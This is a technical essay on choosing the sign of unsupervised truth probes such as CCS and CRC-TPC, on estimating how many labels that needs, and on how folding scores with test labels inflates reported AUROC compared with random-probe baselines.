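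AUROC and Platt scaling probably rarely disagree on the sign when the classes are well separated. If the scores in each class were normally distributed, the two would always agree given enough labels, because the AUROC would be above 0.5 exactly when the true examples had the higher mean. Disagreement is more likely when the scores are skewed, the sample is small or the probe barely separates the classes. AUROC is the natural choice for researchers who will report AUROC anyway, while Platt scaling makes more sense for those who need probabilities.

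Platt scaling can settle the sign of a CCS probe only if someone fits its parameters to labels. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software library for unsupervised probing, presents learnable Platt parameters as a way to avoid the sign ambiguity of the original CCS code. That description could give the impression that labels aren't needed, but parameters fitted to the CCS loss would run into the same tie between the two signs as the probe's own weights and bias.

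### How Mallen and colleagues applied the rule

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) use the 0.5 rule in almost exactly the form given above in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets to make 96 "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name is Bob. On addition problems, for instance, a model learns to accept the true sum with its first digit raised by one as Bob's answer. Researchers can then fit a probe where the model's answers are reliable and test it where they are not.

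For CCS and CRC-TPC, Mallen and colleagues negate the probe's weights if its AUROC on a labelled validation set is below 0.5. They always choose the sign on the source distribution. In their main experiment, the source is Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter of each dataset) and the target is Bob's hard questions (the hardest quarter). The experiment imitates a situation in which people can check easy answers but not hard ones, so using target labels would defeat its purpose.

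In one less realistic experiment, they fitted the unsupervised probes on all the examples, including Bob's and the hard ones, and chose the sign using the correct answers to these questions. They call these labels an oracle because nobody would have them in a real application.

According to a footnote, the researchers used Platt scaling instead of the 0.5 rule for CCS and CRC-TPC. They describe the two as nearly equivalent because AUROC doesn't change when the scores go through an increasing function, which Platt scaling is whenever its slope is positive. They add that minimising cross-entropy "occasionally leads to a different choice of sign", but don't report how often. Someone who repeated the experiments with the 0.5 rule from the main text could therefore get the opposite sign for a few probes. The CCS and CRC-TPC probes could also have an AUROC below 0.5 even on the examples used to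 choose the sign. This couldn't happen with the random probes, because the researchers did require those to have an AUROC of at least 0.5 on the source.

The main text refers to Appendix B, which describes how they fitted the probes but adds nothing about the sign. They chose among ten CCS runs as Burns and colleagues did, but used L-BFGS, a faster optimiser. They also applied LEACE instead of only subtracting group means. LEACE erases all linear information about a chosen property, in this case whether the last token was the positive or the negative answer.

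Mallen and colleagues divided each dataset into three parts. They fine-tuned the language models on the training part, trained the probes on the validation part, and reported results on the test part. They therefore probably chose the sign using the labels of the same examples, up to 4,000 of them, on which they fitted the probe, though they don't spell this out. Reusing examples is less of a problem here than it would be for a supervised probe, because the unsupervised fit didn't use the labels and so cannot have memorised them.

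The researchers also used validation AUROC to choose a layer. They fitted a probe at every layer and took the earliest layer where AUROC exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% of the largest margin at any layer. If the best layer reached 0.90, for example, they would choose the earliest layer at 0.88 or above. The sign has to be chosen before the layer, since a reversed probe with an AUROC of 0.1 would otherwise rank below an uninformative one at 0.5.

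### When only one class has labels

The AUROC rule needs both true and false labelled examples, because AUROC is undefined without both. In one of the 12 datasets, the questions are about whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants. The easy questions are about the largest cities, so the answer is always yes and AUROC can't be calculated. Mallen and colleagues left this dataset out of their results for probes trained on easy questions.

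There is a way round this if some unlabelled examples include false ones. The method comes from positive-unlabelled learning, in which only members of one class have labels. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) defines a proxy AUROC that treats all the unlabelled examples as negative. For a truth probe, this means comparing known true statements with unlabelled ones. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the unlabelled statements are true, and that they resemble the labelled true statements. Comparisons between two true statements then average one half, so the expected proxy is

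$$A_{\text{proxy}} = \tfrac12\rho + (1-\rho)A$$

Rearranging gives $A_{\text{proxy}} - \tfrac12 = (1-\rho)(A - \tfrac12)$. The true statements in the unlabelled set move the proxy towards 0.5 but not past it. If 60% of the unlabelled statements are true and the real AUROC is 0.9, the proxy is 0.66, which gives the same sign. The researcher doesn't need to know $\rho$, only that it is less than one. For the easy questions about cities, $\rho$ is exactly one, so the unlabelled examples would have to include smaller cities. The labelled large cities might then not resemble the true cases among the unlabelled examples.

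### Conventions in other work

For CRC-TPC, EleutherAI suggests choosing the sign that gives the higher accuracy on the training set. For VINC-S, it used AUROC on "a set of labeled examples" to choose the sign, but doesn't specify which examples.

Representation engineering, a family of methods for reading and changing concepts in a model's activations, often uses principal components and so has the same sign ambiguity. Floyed's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* adapts the project's code for another software package and uses the training labels to choose a sign for each component at each layer. Each question has several candidate answers. The code counts how often the correct candidate scores highest along the component and how often it scores lowest, and reverses the component if lowest is more common. In a tie, it leaves the component unchanged.

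With two candidates per question, this rule checks whether the correct one scores higher more than half of the time. With four, it ignores the two middle ranks. Suppose the correct answer always ranks third out of four. It scores above only one of the other three, which suggests that the component points the wrong way, but it is never the highest or the lowest. The counts tie at zero, so the code keeps the wrong sign. Averaging over all comparisons within each question would give 1/3, which is below one half, and so would reverse the sign.

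The published experiments on representation engineering sometimes chose the sign using examples separate from those used to extract the direction. In tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the experiments used 50 science exam questions to extract one direction and 25 others, from a validation set, to choose the sign and the layer. For another direction, they used five generated examples to find the axis and five more to choose the sign. For a third, they used the same six examples for both.

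Canavan and colleagues choose whichever direction has the higher AUROC, citing Burns and colleagues for the practice. They do the same for random probes and for supervised probes trained on examples from only one class, because single-class labels don't determine which direction corresponds to which class. They evaluate all their methods on a held-out test set but don't specify which labels they use to choose the sign.

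| Work | How it chooses the sign | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues, CCS and CRC-TPC | AUROC of at least 0.5 in the main text, Platt scaling in practice | Validation set from the source distribution |
| EleutherAI, CRC-TPC | Higher accuracy | Training set |
| EleutherAI, VINC-S | AUROC | Labelled examples, split not specified |
| Representation engineering, code adapted by Floyed | Correct candidate more often highest than lowest | Training set |
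| Canavan and colleagues, unsupervised probes | Higher AUROC | Split not specified |

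## How many labels the sign needs

The labelled sets in these works range from five examples to about 4,000. The labels only have to show whether the probe's sign is correct or needs reversing, so the number needed depends mostly on how well the probe separates true from false.

### Majority vote

Suppose that the probe, once correctly oriented, would answer a share $q$ of questions correctly, with $q$ above 0.5. One labelled question then gives the wrong sign with probability $1-q$. A second question doesn't help. If the two disagree, the researcher has to toss a coin, and the total chance of a wrong sign is $(1-q)^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2q(1-q)$, which is $1-q$ again. With an odd number $n$ of independent questions there are no ties, and the majority gives the wrong sign with probability

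$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2} \binom{n}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

| Accuracy $q$ | 1 label | 5 labels | 11 labels | 25 labels | 51 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 41% | 37% | 31% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 32% | 25% | 15% | 7% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 16% | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 6% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, gives a simpler upper bound:

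$$P(\text{wrong}) \le e^{-2n(q-0.5)^2}$$

The bound reaches 5% when $n$ is about $1.5/(q-0.5)^2$, which is 38 labels at $q=0.7$ and 150 at $q=0.6$. By the exact formula, only 17 labels are needed at 0.7 and fewer than 70 at 0.6. Either way, halving the distance between $q$ and 0.5 roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

### AUROC from a small sample

The AUROC of a small validation set can also fall on the wrong side of 0.5. To estimate how often, one needs its standard error, for which Hanley and McNeil give a formula. With $n_T$ true and $n_F$ false examples and a true AUROC of $A$ (the value an unlimited sample would give), it is

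$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_T-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_F-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_T\, n_F}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random true examples both outrank a random false one, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random true example outranks two random false ones. If the scores follow exponential distributions, $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions changed the standard error very little.

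If the estimated AUROC is roughly normally distributed around $A$, the chance of a wrong sign is $\Phi\big(-(A-0.5)/SE\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a correctly oriented probe with $A = 0.7$ and ten labelled examples of each class, $Q_1 = 0.538$, $Q_2 = 0.576$ and the standard error is 0.119. The estimate has to fall 1.68 standard errors below its expected value to cross 0.5, which happens about 5% of the time.

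| Labels per class | $A = 0.55$ | $A = 0.6$ | $A = 0.7$ | $A = 0.8$ | $A = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 30% | 12% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 35% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 25 | 27% | 11% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 19% | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 11% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Ten labelled examples from each class give 100 pairwise comparisons, but these reuse the same 20 examples, so at $A=0.7$ they are equivalent to about 15 independent comparisons. Using AUROC is still more efficient with the labels than taking a majority vote. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to an accuracy of about 64% at the best cut-off. A majority vote among 21 labels would then give the wrong sign between 8% and 9% of the time.

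The approximation is worst for good probes with few labels. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that the estimates are skewed towards 0.5, especially when the true AUROC is close to 1 and fewer than about five misranked pairs are expected (counting independent pairs). This is why the 0.01% in the top right of the table is too low by a factor of more than thirty. Working through the possible orderings of five true and five false examples under the exponential model gives 0.4%, which is still a small risk.

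### Castelli and Cover's theorems

In the 1990s Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover studied a more general version of this problem, in which unlabelled data reveal two groups and labelled data only have to name them. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, describe the 1995 result. Each example is true with probability $\eta$, and its features then come from a density $f_T$ if it is true and $f_F$ if it is false. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of unlabelled examples and an identifiable mixture, which means that the unlabelled data are compatible with only one pair of densities. With $n$ labelled examples, the classifier's error then exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

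$$e^{-Dn + o(n)}, \qquad D = -\ln\Big(2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)} \int \sqrt{f_T(x)\, f_F(x)}\, dx\Big)$$

where $o(n)$ stands for terms that grow more slowly than $n$. The integral measures how much the two groups overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical densities.

The majority vote is a special case. If the probe gives only yes-or-no answers and the classes are balanced, the integral is $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ and the factor in front of it is 1. Each extra label therefore multiplies the bound by $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.92 at $q=0.7$ and 0.6 at $q=0.9$. This multiplier equals $\sqrt{1-4(q-0.5)^2}$, which is never more than $e^{-2(q-0.5)^2}$, so the bound shrinks at least as fast with each label as Hoeffding's.

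The 1996 paper dealt with a limited number $u$ of unlabelled examples. It assumed that the two densities were known, but not which class each belonged to or how common each class was. As Sinha and Belkin (2007), in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, restate it, the excess error is then

$$O(1/u) + e^{-Dn + o(n)}$$

so labelled examples reduce their part of the error exponentially, while unlabelled ones reduce theirs only in proportion to $1/u$. Sinha and Belkin also cite a related theorem by Ratsaby and Venkatesh for two equally common Gaussian groups. There the number of unlabelled examples grows with the dimension of the data, but the number of labels does not. This matters for activations with thousands of entries, since a supervised probe has to learn a weight for each entry from its labels, while the sign remains a single binary choice.

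Naming more than two groups takes more labels, if only because each group has to appear among the labelled examples. In *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018) derived a bound of order $K \log K$ on the number of labels for $K$ classes, without assuming a particular form for the densities.

A truth probe may not meet the conditions of these theorems. Identifiability is the most doubtful condition, because an unsupervised objective can split the data into groups other than true and false, such as the pleasant and unpleasant answers that Schouten and Bloem found in COPA. The theorems also require the labels to be correct, independent and from the same distribution as the unlabelled data.

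In Sinha and Belkin's analysis, when the assumed densities are only approximately right, labels at first reduce error exponentially, down to a floor set by how wrong the model is. After that, extra labels reduce error much more slowly, and only if the researcher uses them to learn a new boundary. For a truth probe, this would mean refitting the axis with supervision, not just choosing its sign.

### What raises the number

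**Related examples.** Paraphrases of one statement are not independent evidence, since a probe that misclassifies one wording will probably misclassify the others. Suppose there are 11 statements with five paraphrases each, and a probe with $q=0.6$ always gives the paraphrases of a statement the same answer. Treating them as 55 independent labels gives a 7% chance of a wrong sign, but the actual chance is 25%, the same as with 11 independent labels.

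Real cases usually lie in between. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups of related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times as large. The required sample grows with the square of this ratio, so the 2,500 answers gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The Python library *evalci* (2026) is designed to calculate clustered errors from the results of language model tests.

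When one class has very few examples, adding more of the other soon stops helping. With 100 true labels and two false ones, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a 10% to 11% chance of a wrong sign at $A=0.7$, about twice the chance with ten of each. Even an unlimited number of true labels would only lower it to about 10%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from where the two false statements happen to score. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) tests how well various scores predict that a small perturbation will flip a model's output, and warns that an AUROC near one can rest on only one or three flips. It therefore prints the number of flips next to each result. It is similarly useful to print the number of labels in each class next to a validation AUROC.

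**Wrong labels.** If each label is wrong with probability $e$, regardless of the question, the probe agrees with a label with probability

$$0.5 + (1-2e)(q-0.5)$$

If a random fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, the agreement's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by $1-2e$. The agreement therefore moves closer to 0.5 but doesn't cross it unless more than half of the labels are wrong. The number of labels required by Hoeffding's bound rises by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is about 1.6 when 10% are wrong and 4 when 25% are. With balanced classes, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 is also multiplied by $1-2e$.

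Systematic label errors can do more harm than random ones. Suppose the probe is right on 70% of questions and the labels are wrong on 25%. If the label errors are random, the probe and labels agree 60% of the time, and enough labels will give the correct sign. But if every label error falls on a question that the probe gets right, they agree only 45% of the time, and collecting more labels makes choosing the wrong sign more likely. People's errors often follow a pattern, as Bob's do in the datasets of Mallen and colleagues, where he calls a film or product review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

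### When to leave the sign undetermined

The 0.5 rule returns a sign even when the labels contain almost no information about it. A useless probe, with a true AUROC of 0.5, will rarely score exactly 0.5 on a finite sample. With ten labels of each class, the standard error of its AUROC is 0.13, so scores between 0.24 and 0.76 are consistent with chance. With 50 of each, the range is 0.39 to 0.61.

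Probes trained on shuffled labels show a similar spread. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) retrained probes for the correctness of medical answers on such labels. The average AUROC across layers was 0.488, but the highest was 0.622. Checking many layers makes it more likely that at least one will have a high AUROC.

A validation AUROC of 0.53 from a small sample is poor evidence for either sign. If the probe does separate the classes slightly, a sign chosen from this result will be wrong almost half the time. It is better to leave the sign undetermined unless the 95% interval for the AUROC lies entirely on one side of 0.5. The researcher keeps the probe if the interval is above 0.5 and reverses it if the interval is below.

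One way to get such an interval is the bootstrap:

1. Freeze the probe and its current sign.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled true examples, with replacement, and do the same for the false ones.
3. Compute the AUROC of the new sample, without reversing it if it is below 0.5.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

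Reversing AUROCs below 0.5 in step 3 would put every replicate at or above 0.5 and hide the uncertainty about the sign. If the data include paraphrases, the researcher should resample whole groups of paraphrases. Some samples may contain only one class, which leaves the AUROC undefined, so the number of usable replicates is worth reporting too.

The earlier example with four true and four false statements had an AUROC of 3/16, so the 0.5 rule reversed the probe. Of the 65,536 equally likely resamples of those statements, 6.6% give an AUROC of 0.5 or more. This exceeds the 2.5% allowed in the upper tail, so the interval includes 0.5 and the sign should stay undetermined.

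Requiring the AUROC to fall outside the range for a useless probe can leave the sign undetermined when there are few labels. At a true AUROC of 0.7, this would happen about 70% of the time with ten labels of each class and about 5% of the time with 50 of each.

Bootstrap intervals are unreliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small language model tests and found that both bootstrap and normal-approximation intervals were too narrow. They measured accuracy and related scores, not AUROC, but the bootstrap can fail for AUROC too. If two true statements both outrank two false ones, every resample has an AUROC of 1 and the interval has no width. Yet a useless probe would separate two true and two false statements perfectly, in one direction or the other, a third of the time. That figure falls to 10% with three of each and 3% with four of each,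 so even perfect separation shouldn't settle the sign with fewer than four of each.

For accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. This assumption suits the sign problem because it favours neither orientation. If a probe gets seven of ten labelled questions right, the Bayesian calculation gives an 89% probability that its sign is correct. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%, which again leaves the sign undetermined because it includes 50%.

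The width of the interval indicates what to do next. If it runs from 0.35 to 0.80, the probe may be good and more labels could settle its sign. If it runs from 0.47 to 0.53, the probe barely ranks true statements differently from false ones, and the researcher needs a different axis.

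## How reported scores rise when test labels choose the sign

Some researchers skip the validation set and choose the sign using the test labels. Burns and colleagues did this "for simplicity". On each test set, they computed the accuracy under both signs and reported the higher one. The result is a folded score, $\max(a, 1-a)$ for an accuracy or AUROC of $a$. It cannot fall below 0.5, and a probe that gets 30% of the answers right counts as 70% accurate.

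This gave CCS and CRC-TPC a small advantage over zero-shot prompting in the comparison, because their folded accuracy can't fall below 50%. A prompted model's accuracy can, because its "Yes" already means yes and there is no sign to choose.

### Folding pure noise

Burns and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from most datasets and kept 40% of them for testing, or 400 questions. COPA has only 500 examples, so its test set has 200. Suppose a useless probe has an even chance of being right on each of $n$ independent questions. Its accuracy $a$ has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, which is 0.025 for 400 questions. Folding turns $a$ into $\tfrac12 + |a - \tfrac12|$, so a deviation in either direction raises the score above ½.

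If a deviation $X$ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its absolute value follows a folded normal distribution, whose mean is

$$\mathbb{E}|X| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx = \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Substituting $\sigma = 1/(2\sqrt n)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(a, 1-a)\big] \approx \frac12 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

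For 400 questions this is 0.52, so a probe with no information at all reports 52% on average. The same calculation works for AUROC, which has a slightly larger standard error:

| Test questions | Mean folded accuracy | Folded accuracy exceeded 1 time in 20 | Mean folded AUROC (balanced classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 59.8% | 0.546 |
| 200 | 52.8% | 56.9% | 0.533 |
| 400 | 52.0% | 54.9% | 0.523 |
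| 1,000 | 51.3% | 53.1% | 0.515 |

Averaging over many test sets doesn't remove this bias. Over 100 independent test sets of 400 questions, the mean folded accuracy of useless probes would still be 52%, with a standard error of only 0.15 percentage points. Anyone who compared that mean with 50% would wrongly conclude that the probes did better than chance.

The bias from noise disappears quickly as probes improve. With 400 questions, a probe with true accuracy of 52% scores 52.6% on average, and at 55% the excess is less than 0.1 percentage points. Sampling noise therefore explains almost none of the 71.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues reported for CCS.

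### Untrained probes on real activations

The calculation above treats a useless probe's answers as independent coin tosses, but the mistakes of a random direction in a model's activations are correlated across questions. In an extreme case, every true example has the activation $+t$ and every false one has $-t$. A random weight vector $w$ then gives every true example the score $w^\top t$ and every false one the score $-w^\top t$, so a random probe is equally likely to get everything right or everything wrong. The average accuracy of such probes is 50%, but their average folded accuracy is 100%, and a larger test set would not change either figure.

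Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured this effect on real activations by evaluating CCS probes at their random starting weights, without any training. Each probe's weights were a vector of normally distributed numbers, rescaled to length one. The experiment used ten random seeds and two models from the original CCS paper, the 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA and GPT-J. For each model, it included only the datasets on which a supervised linear probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of these datasets, the untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy.

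Roger attributed this to the evaluation method, which flips all the predictions when accuracy is below 50% and so uses one bit of information from the test labels. CCS and supervised probes still did better than one would expect from lucky random probes. Roger recommended comparing CCS with random probes instead of with a 50% guessing rate.

In a comment under the post, Burns agreed about the baseline but disputed the description of CCS as better than random but "not by a huge margin". Going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Measured from 50%, the reduction would have been tenfold. Burns also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. UnifiedQA was trained on question answering, which could make truth unusually prominent in its activations, and Burns recalled that random directions had been close to chance in one narrow setting.

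The choice of datasets supports that doubt. Requiring 90% supervised accuracy selects cases where the two classes lie far apart, which is also where random directions should work best. The 75% therefore can't be fairly compared with the 71.2% average for CCS, which includes much harder datasets and other models. But on the easy datasets, where CCS looks most impressive, much of its improvement over guessing does not depend on training.

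### Why an arbitrary direction discriminates

A formula for the size of this effect comes from work on a different concept, evaluation awareness, which concerns whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, considers two classes whose mean activations differ by a vector $\delta$ and whose activations vary around those means with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For a random direction $u$ of length one in $d$ dimensions,

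$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^\top u)^2\big] = \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{d}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u^\top \Sigma\, u\big] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}$$

The first expression is the squared gap between the class means along $u$, and the second is the variance within a class. The trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all dimensions. Dividing one by the other cancels $d$. If $d'$ is the gap measured in standard deviations, then

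$$\mathbb{E}[d'^2] \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\big(d'/\sqrt2\big)$$

If the classes differed along only one direction, the ratio would be about $1/d$. With $d = 4{,}000$, that gives an AUROC of 0.504, about what most people probably expect from a random probe. A ratio of 0.06 gives 0.57, and a ratio of 1 gives 0.76.

Noël found ratios between a hundred and a thousand times larger than $1/d$. The formula predicted a mean AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed mean was 0.599. Both must be folded values. Since $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to one, the unfolded mean is 0.5 for any activations.

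The formula gives the right order of magnitude but doesn't explain differences between models. The ratio varied by a factor of 8.2 across models, while the observed AUROC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605. One possible reason is that the formula assumes both classes have the same covariance, which is unlikely here because the positive examples were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the negative ones were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words also separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.993, so a direction could separate them without representing anything about evaluation.

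The formula also suggests why random probes did so well in Roger's experiment. Contrast pairs and mean normalisation reduce the total variance but not the part due to truth, so they should raise the ratio and therefore the folded accuracy of a typical direction.

Random-probe results can look contradictory when some are folded and others aren't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested random directions on 100 prompts from each of two datasets, with ten draws for each layer of six models, and reported AUROCs close to 0.5 throughout. It does not mention folding. An unfolded distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.12 has a folded mean of about 0.6, so one paper could report 0.5 and another 0.6 for the same probes. The mean of 0.5 doesn't show how well individual directions discriminate, but the paper's bands around 0.5 are narrow, which suggests that most arbitrary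 directions were nearly useless on those prompts.

### The spread of random directions

The unfolded mean is always 0.5, so a random baseline is informative only if it includes the spread. The spread changes the conclusion in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026). Yen altered a year in each biography, then asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to split the biographies into single claims. When the instructions allowed corrections, the model sometimes restored the original year from memory. Yen trained a supervised probe on a standard dataset of conflicts between a passage and a model's knowledge, then applied it to these claims without retraining.

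The probe's AUROC for separating conflicting claims from legitimate ones was 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11. Both scores were within the range that covers the middle 95% of random directions. Folding them around 0.5 would give 0.78 and 0.82, which would make the probe look like a good axis with the wrong sign.

One of the comparisons set 108 claims with the original year against 62 that copied the altered one. With that many examples, sampling error alone would put the AUROCs of 95% of useless probes between about 0.41 and 0.59, but random directions at layer 28 ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. The usual standard error estimates how much the AUROC of one fixed probe would change with new examples, not how much AUROC varies between directions. A probe can therefore have a narrow confidence interval far from 0.5 and still be no better than an arbitrary direction.

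To test a probe against $K$ random directions with AUROCs $A_1, \dots, A_K$, Yen computed

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : |A_k - 0.5| \ge |A - 0.5|\}}{K + 1}$$

where $A$ is the probe's own AUROC and $\#$ counts the directions that satisfy the condition. This folds the probe and the random directions alike, so neither has an advantage. Because the study examined 21 layers, it also applied the Holm correction, which raises the $p$-values to allow for the number of tests. At layer 18, an AUROC of 0.90 had $p = 0.046$ before the correction and 0.93 after it. Layer 28, at 0.94, was the only layer to remain significant, with an adjusted $p$ of 0.03.

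Even that result depended on how Yen drew the random directions. It held when all directions were equally likely and when they had the covariance of the probe's training activations. When they had the covariance of the claim activations, the ranges became even wider and the adjusted $p$ at layer 28 rose to 0.19. This is probably because high-variance directions separate these claims well, though Yen did not test this. CRC-TPC looks for a high-variance direction, so a baseline with matching covariance seems more relevant for that method.

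The baseline also needs enough random directions. With 100, the smallest possible $p$ is about 0.01, which becomes 0.21 after correction for 21 layers, so no probe could reach significance, however good it was.

### Effective AUROC

Papers sometimes report folded scores under another name. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) looks for directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones in 12 small models, and reports an "effective AUROC", defined as $\max(\text{AUROC}, 1-\text{AUROC})$. For the unsupervised directions, the labels of the evaluation set choose the sign.

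This does not affect the main result, because the sign of the best supervised method, which reached a mean of 0.982, came from the labels used to fit it. The weaker, unsupervised directions are harder to interpret. One of them, the first principal component of the harmless requests' activations, averaged 0.665, while a baseline of one random vector per model averaged 0.641. The random vectors scored between 0.542 and 0.741 and beat the principal component in four of the 12 models.

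Sampling noise accounts for very little of this. On the evaluation set of 670 harmful and 750 harmless requests, a score unrelated to the labels would have an average folded AUROC of 0.512. The other 0.13 comes from how the two classes are arranged in the activations.

Some of the confidence intervals also look folded. For Gemma-3, another unsupervised score has an effective AUROC of 0.511 with a 95% interval from 0.501 to 0.536. With this many examples, the standard error is about 0.015, so an ordinary interval would run from about 0.48 to 0.54 and include 0.5, the chance level. Folding each bootstrap replicate would produce an interval like the published one, which only appears to exclude 0.5.

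### Choosing the layer as well

Folding has a larger effect when researchers also choose the layer by the folded score. Studies of evaluation awareness often report the largest value of $|\text{AUROC} - 0.5|$ across layers. A random direction then gets one chance per layer to score well, although these chances add less than independent ones would because neighbouring layers are similar.

Noël compared scores of this kind published by Archit Manek with the scores of meaningless control directions. The original method averages the activation differences within 204 pairs of prompts, where both prompts in a pair contain the same question but different answer letters. The control multiplies each difference by $+1$ or $-1$ at random before averaging. It keeps the prompts, the estimator and the choice of layer, but the differences no longer point consistently from one class to the other.

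These control directions scored 70% to 116% of the published values across four models and two prompt formats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published value was 0.190, equivalent to a folded AUROC of 0.69, and the control averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. No model was two standard deviations above its control in both formats. Noël says this does not mean the original directions contain nothing, but the scores alone can't show that they contain more than the control does.

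### Random probes oriented on other examples

Mallen and colleagues also compared their probes with a random baseline, but chose the signs on the source distribution. In their main experiment, they chose a random probe's sign on Alice's easy questions and tested the probe on Bob's hard ones, so it got the same help from labels as CCS or CRC-TPC. It can also fail in the same way, if the chosen sign is right on the easy questions but wrong on the hard ones.

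This baseline is usually lower than a folded one. Let $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$ be the differences between the class means on the source and target examples, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. If the entries of $w$ are independent normal variables and its sign makes $w^\top\delta_S$ positive, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w^\top \delta_T\big] = \cos\theta \;\cdot\; \mathbb{E}\,\big|w^\top \delta_T\big|$$

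The left-hand side is the average gap between the target classes when the sign comes from the source, and the expectation on the right is the gap after folding on the target. If truth has the same direction in both sets, $\cos\theta = 1$ and the two baselines agree. At 60 degrees, the average gap for random probes is half the folded gap, and at 90 degrees it is zero. When the directions differ, a folded baseline would therefore be too high for a probe whose sign came from the source.

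The study also reports unfolded scores for its trained probes. In its first version, which covered only addition problems, CCS probes fitted on all the examples had a mean AUROC of 0.47 on Bob's hard questions with one prompt format. The researchers had chosen the signs of these probes using correct labels from the whole training distribution. Folding each score on the test set would have raised the mean to at least 0.5 and hidden that some probes ranked false statements above true ones.

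### What a fair report contains

Choosing the sign on separate examples removes the bias caused by sampling noise. If labels are too scarce for a validation set, a researcher can split the test set in two, choose the sign on each half and use it to score the other half. If the questions are independent, a useless probe then scores 50% on average. If the two halves give opposite signs, that is a reason to doubt both signs.

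Separate examples do much less about the other source of high scores. Had Roger chosen the signs on held-out questions from the same datasets, the random probes would probably still have averaged close to 75%, since a direction that happens to separate the classes in one sample will usually separate them in the next. So a fair report needs a random-probe baseline even when the test labels played no part in choosing the sign:

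1. Draw at least 1,000 random weight vectors, some with all directions equally likely and some with the covariance of the activations.
2. Give them the same prompts, normalisation and choice of layers as the trained probe.
3. Choose the sign of each one on the same labelled examples and by the same rule.
4. Score them on the same test set without folding.
5. Report the median and the 95th percentile of their scores, and the share of them that do at least as well as the trained probe.

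If the researcher chose the trained probe's layer by validation AUROC, step 2 includes choosing each random probe's layer the same way. Yen also recommends showing the results for every layer and fitting a reference probe directly on the test distribution. In that study, these reference probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on every comparison, including one that only distinguished two versions of the text, so a probe could easily get a high AUROC for reasons unrelated to conflict.

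The trained probe's own test score should also stay unfolded. If a probe has an accuracy of 90% on one dataset and 10% on another, its mean is 50%, but folding each score separately gives 90% on both, as if one sign had worked throughout. Readers can't recover the original scores from the folded ones, because a folded 90% could have been 90% or 10%. For older results that report only folded scores, the fairest available comparison is with random probes folded on the same test sets, as in Roger's experiment.

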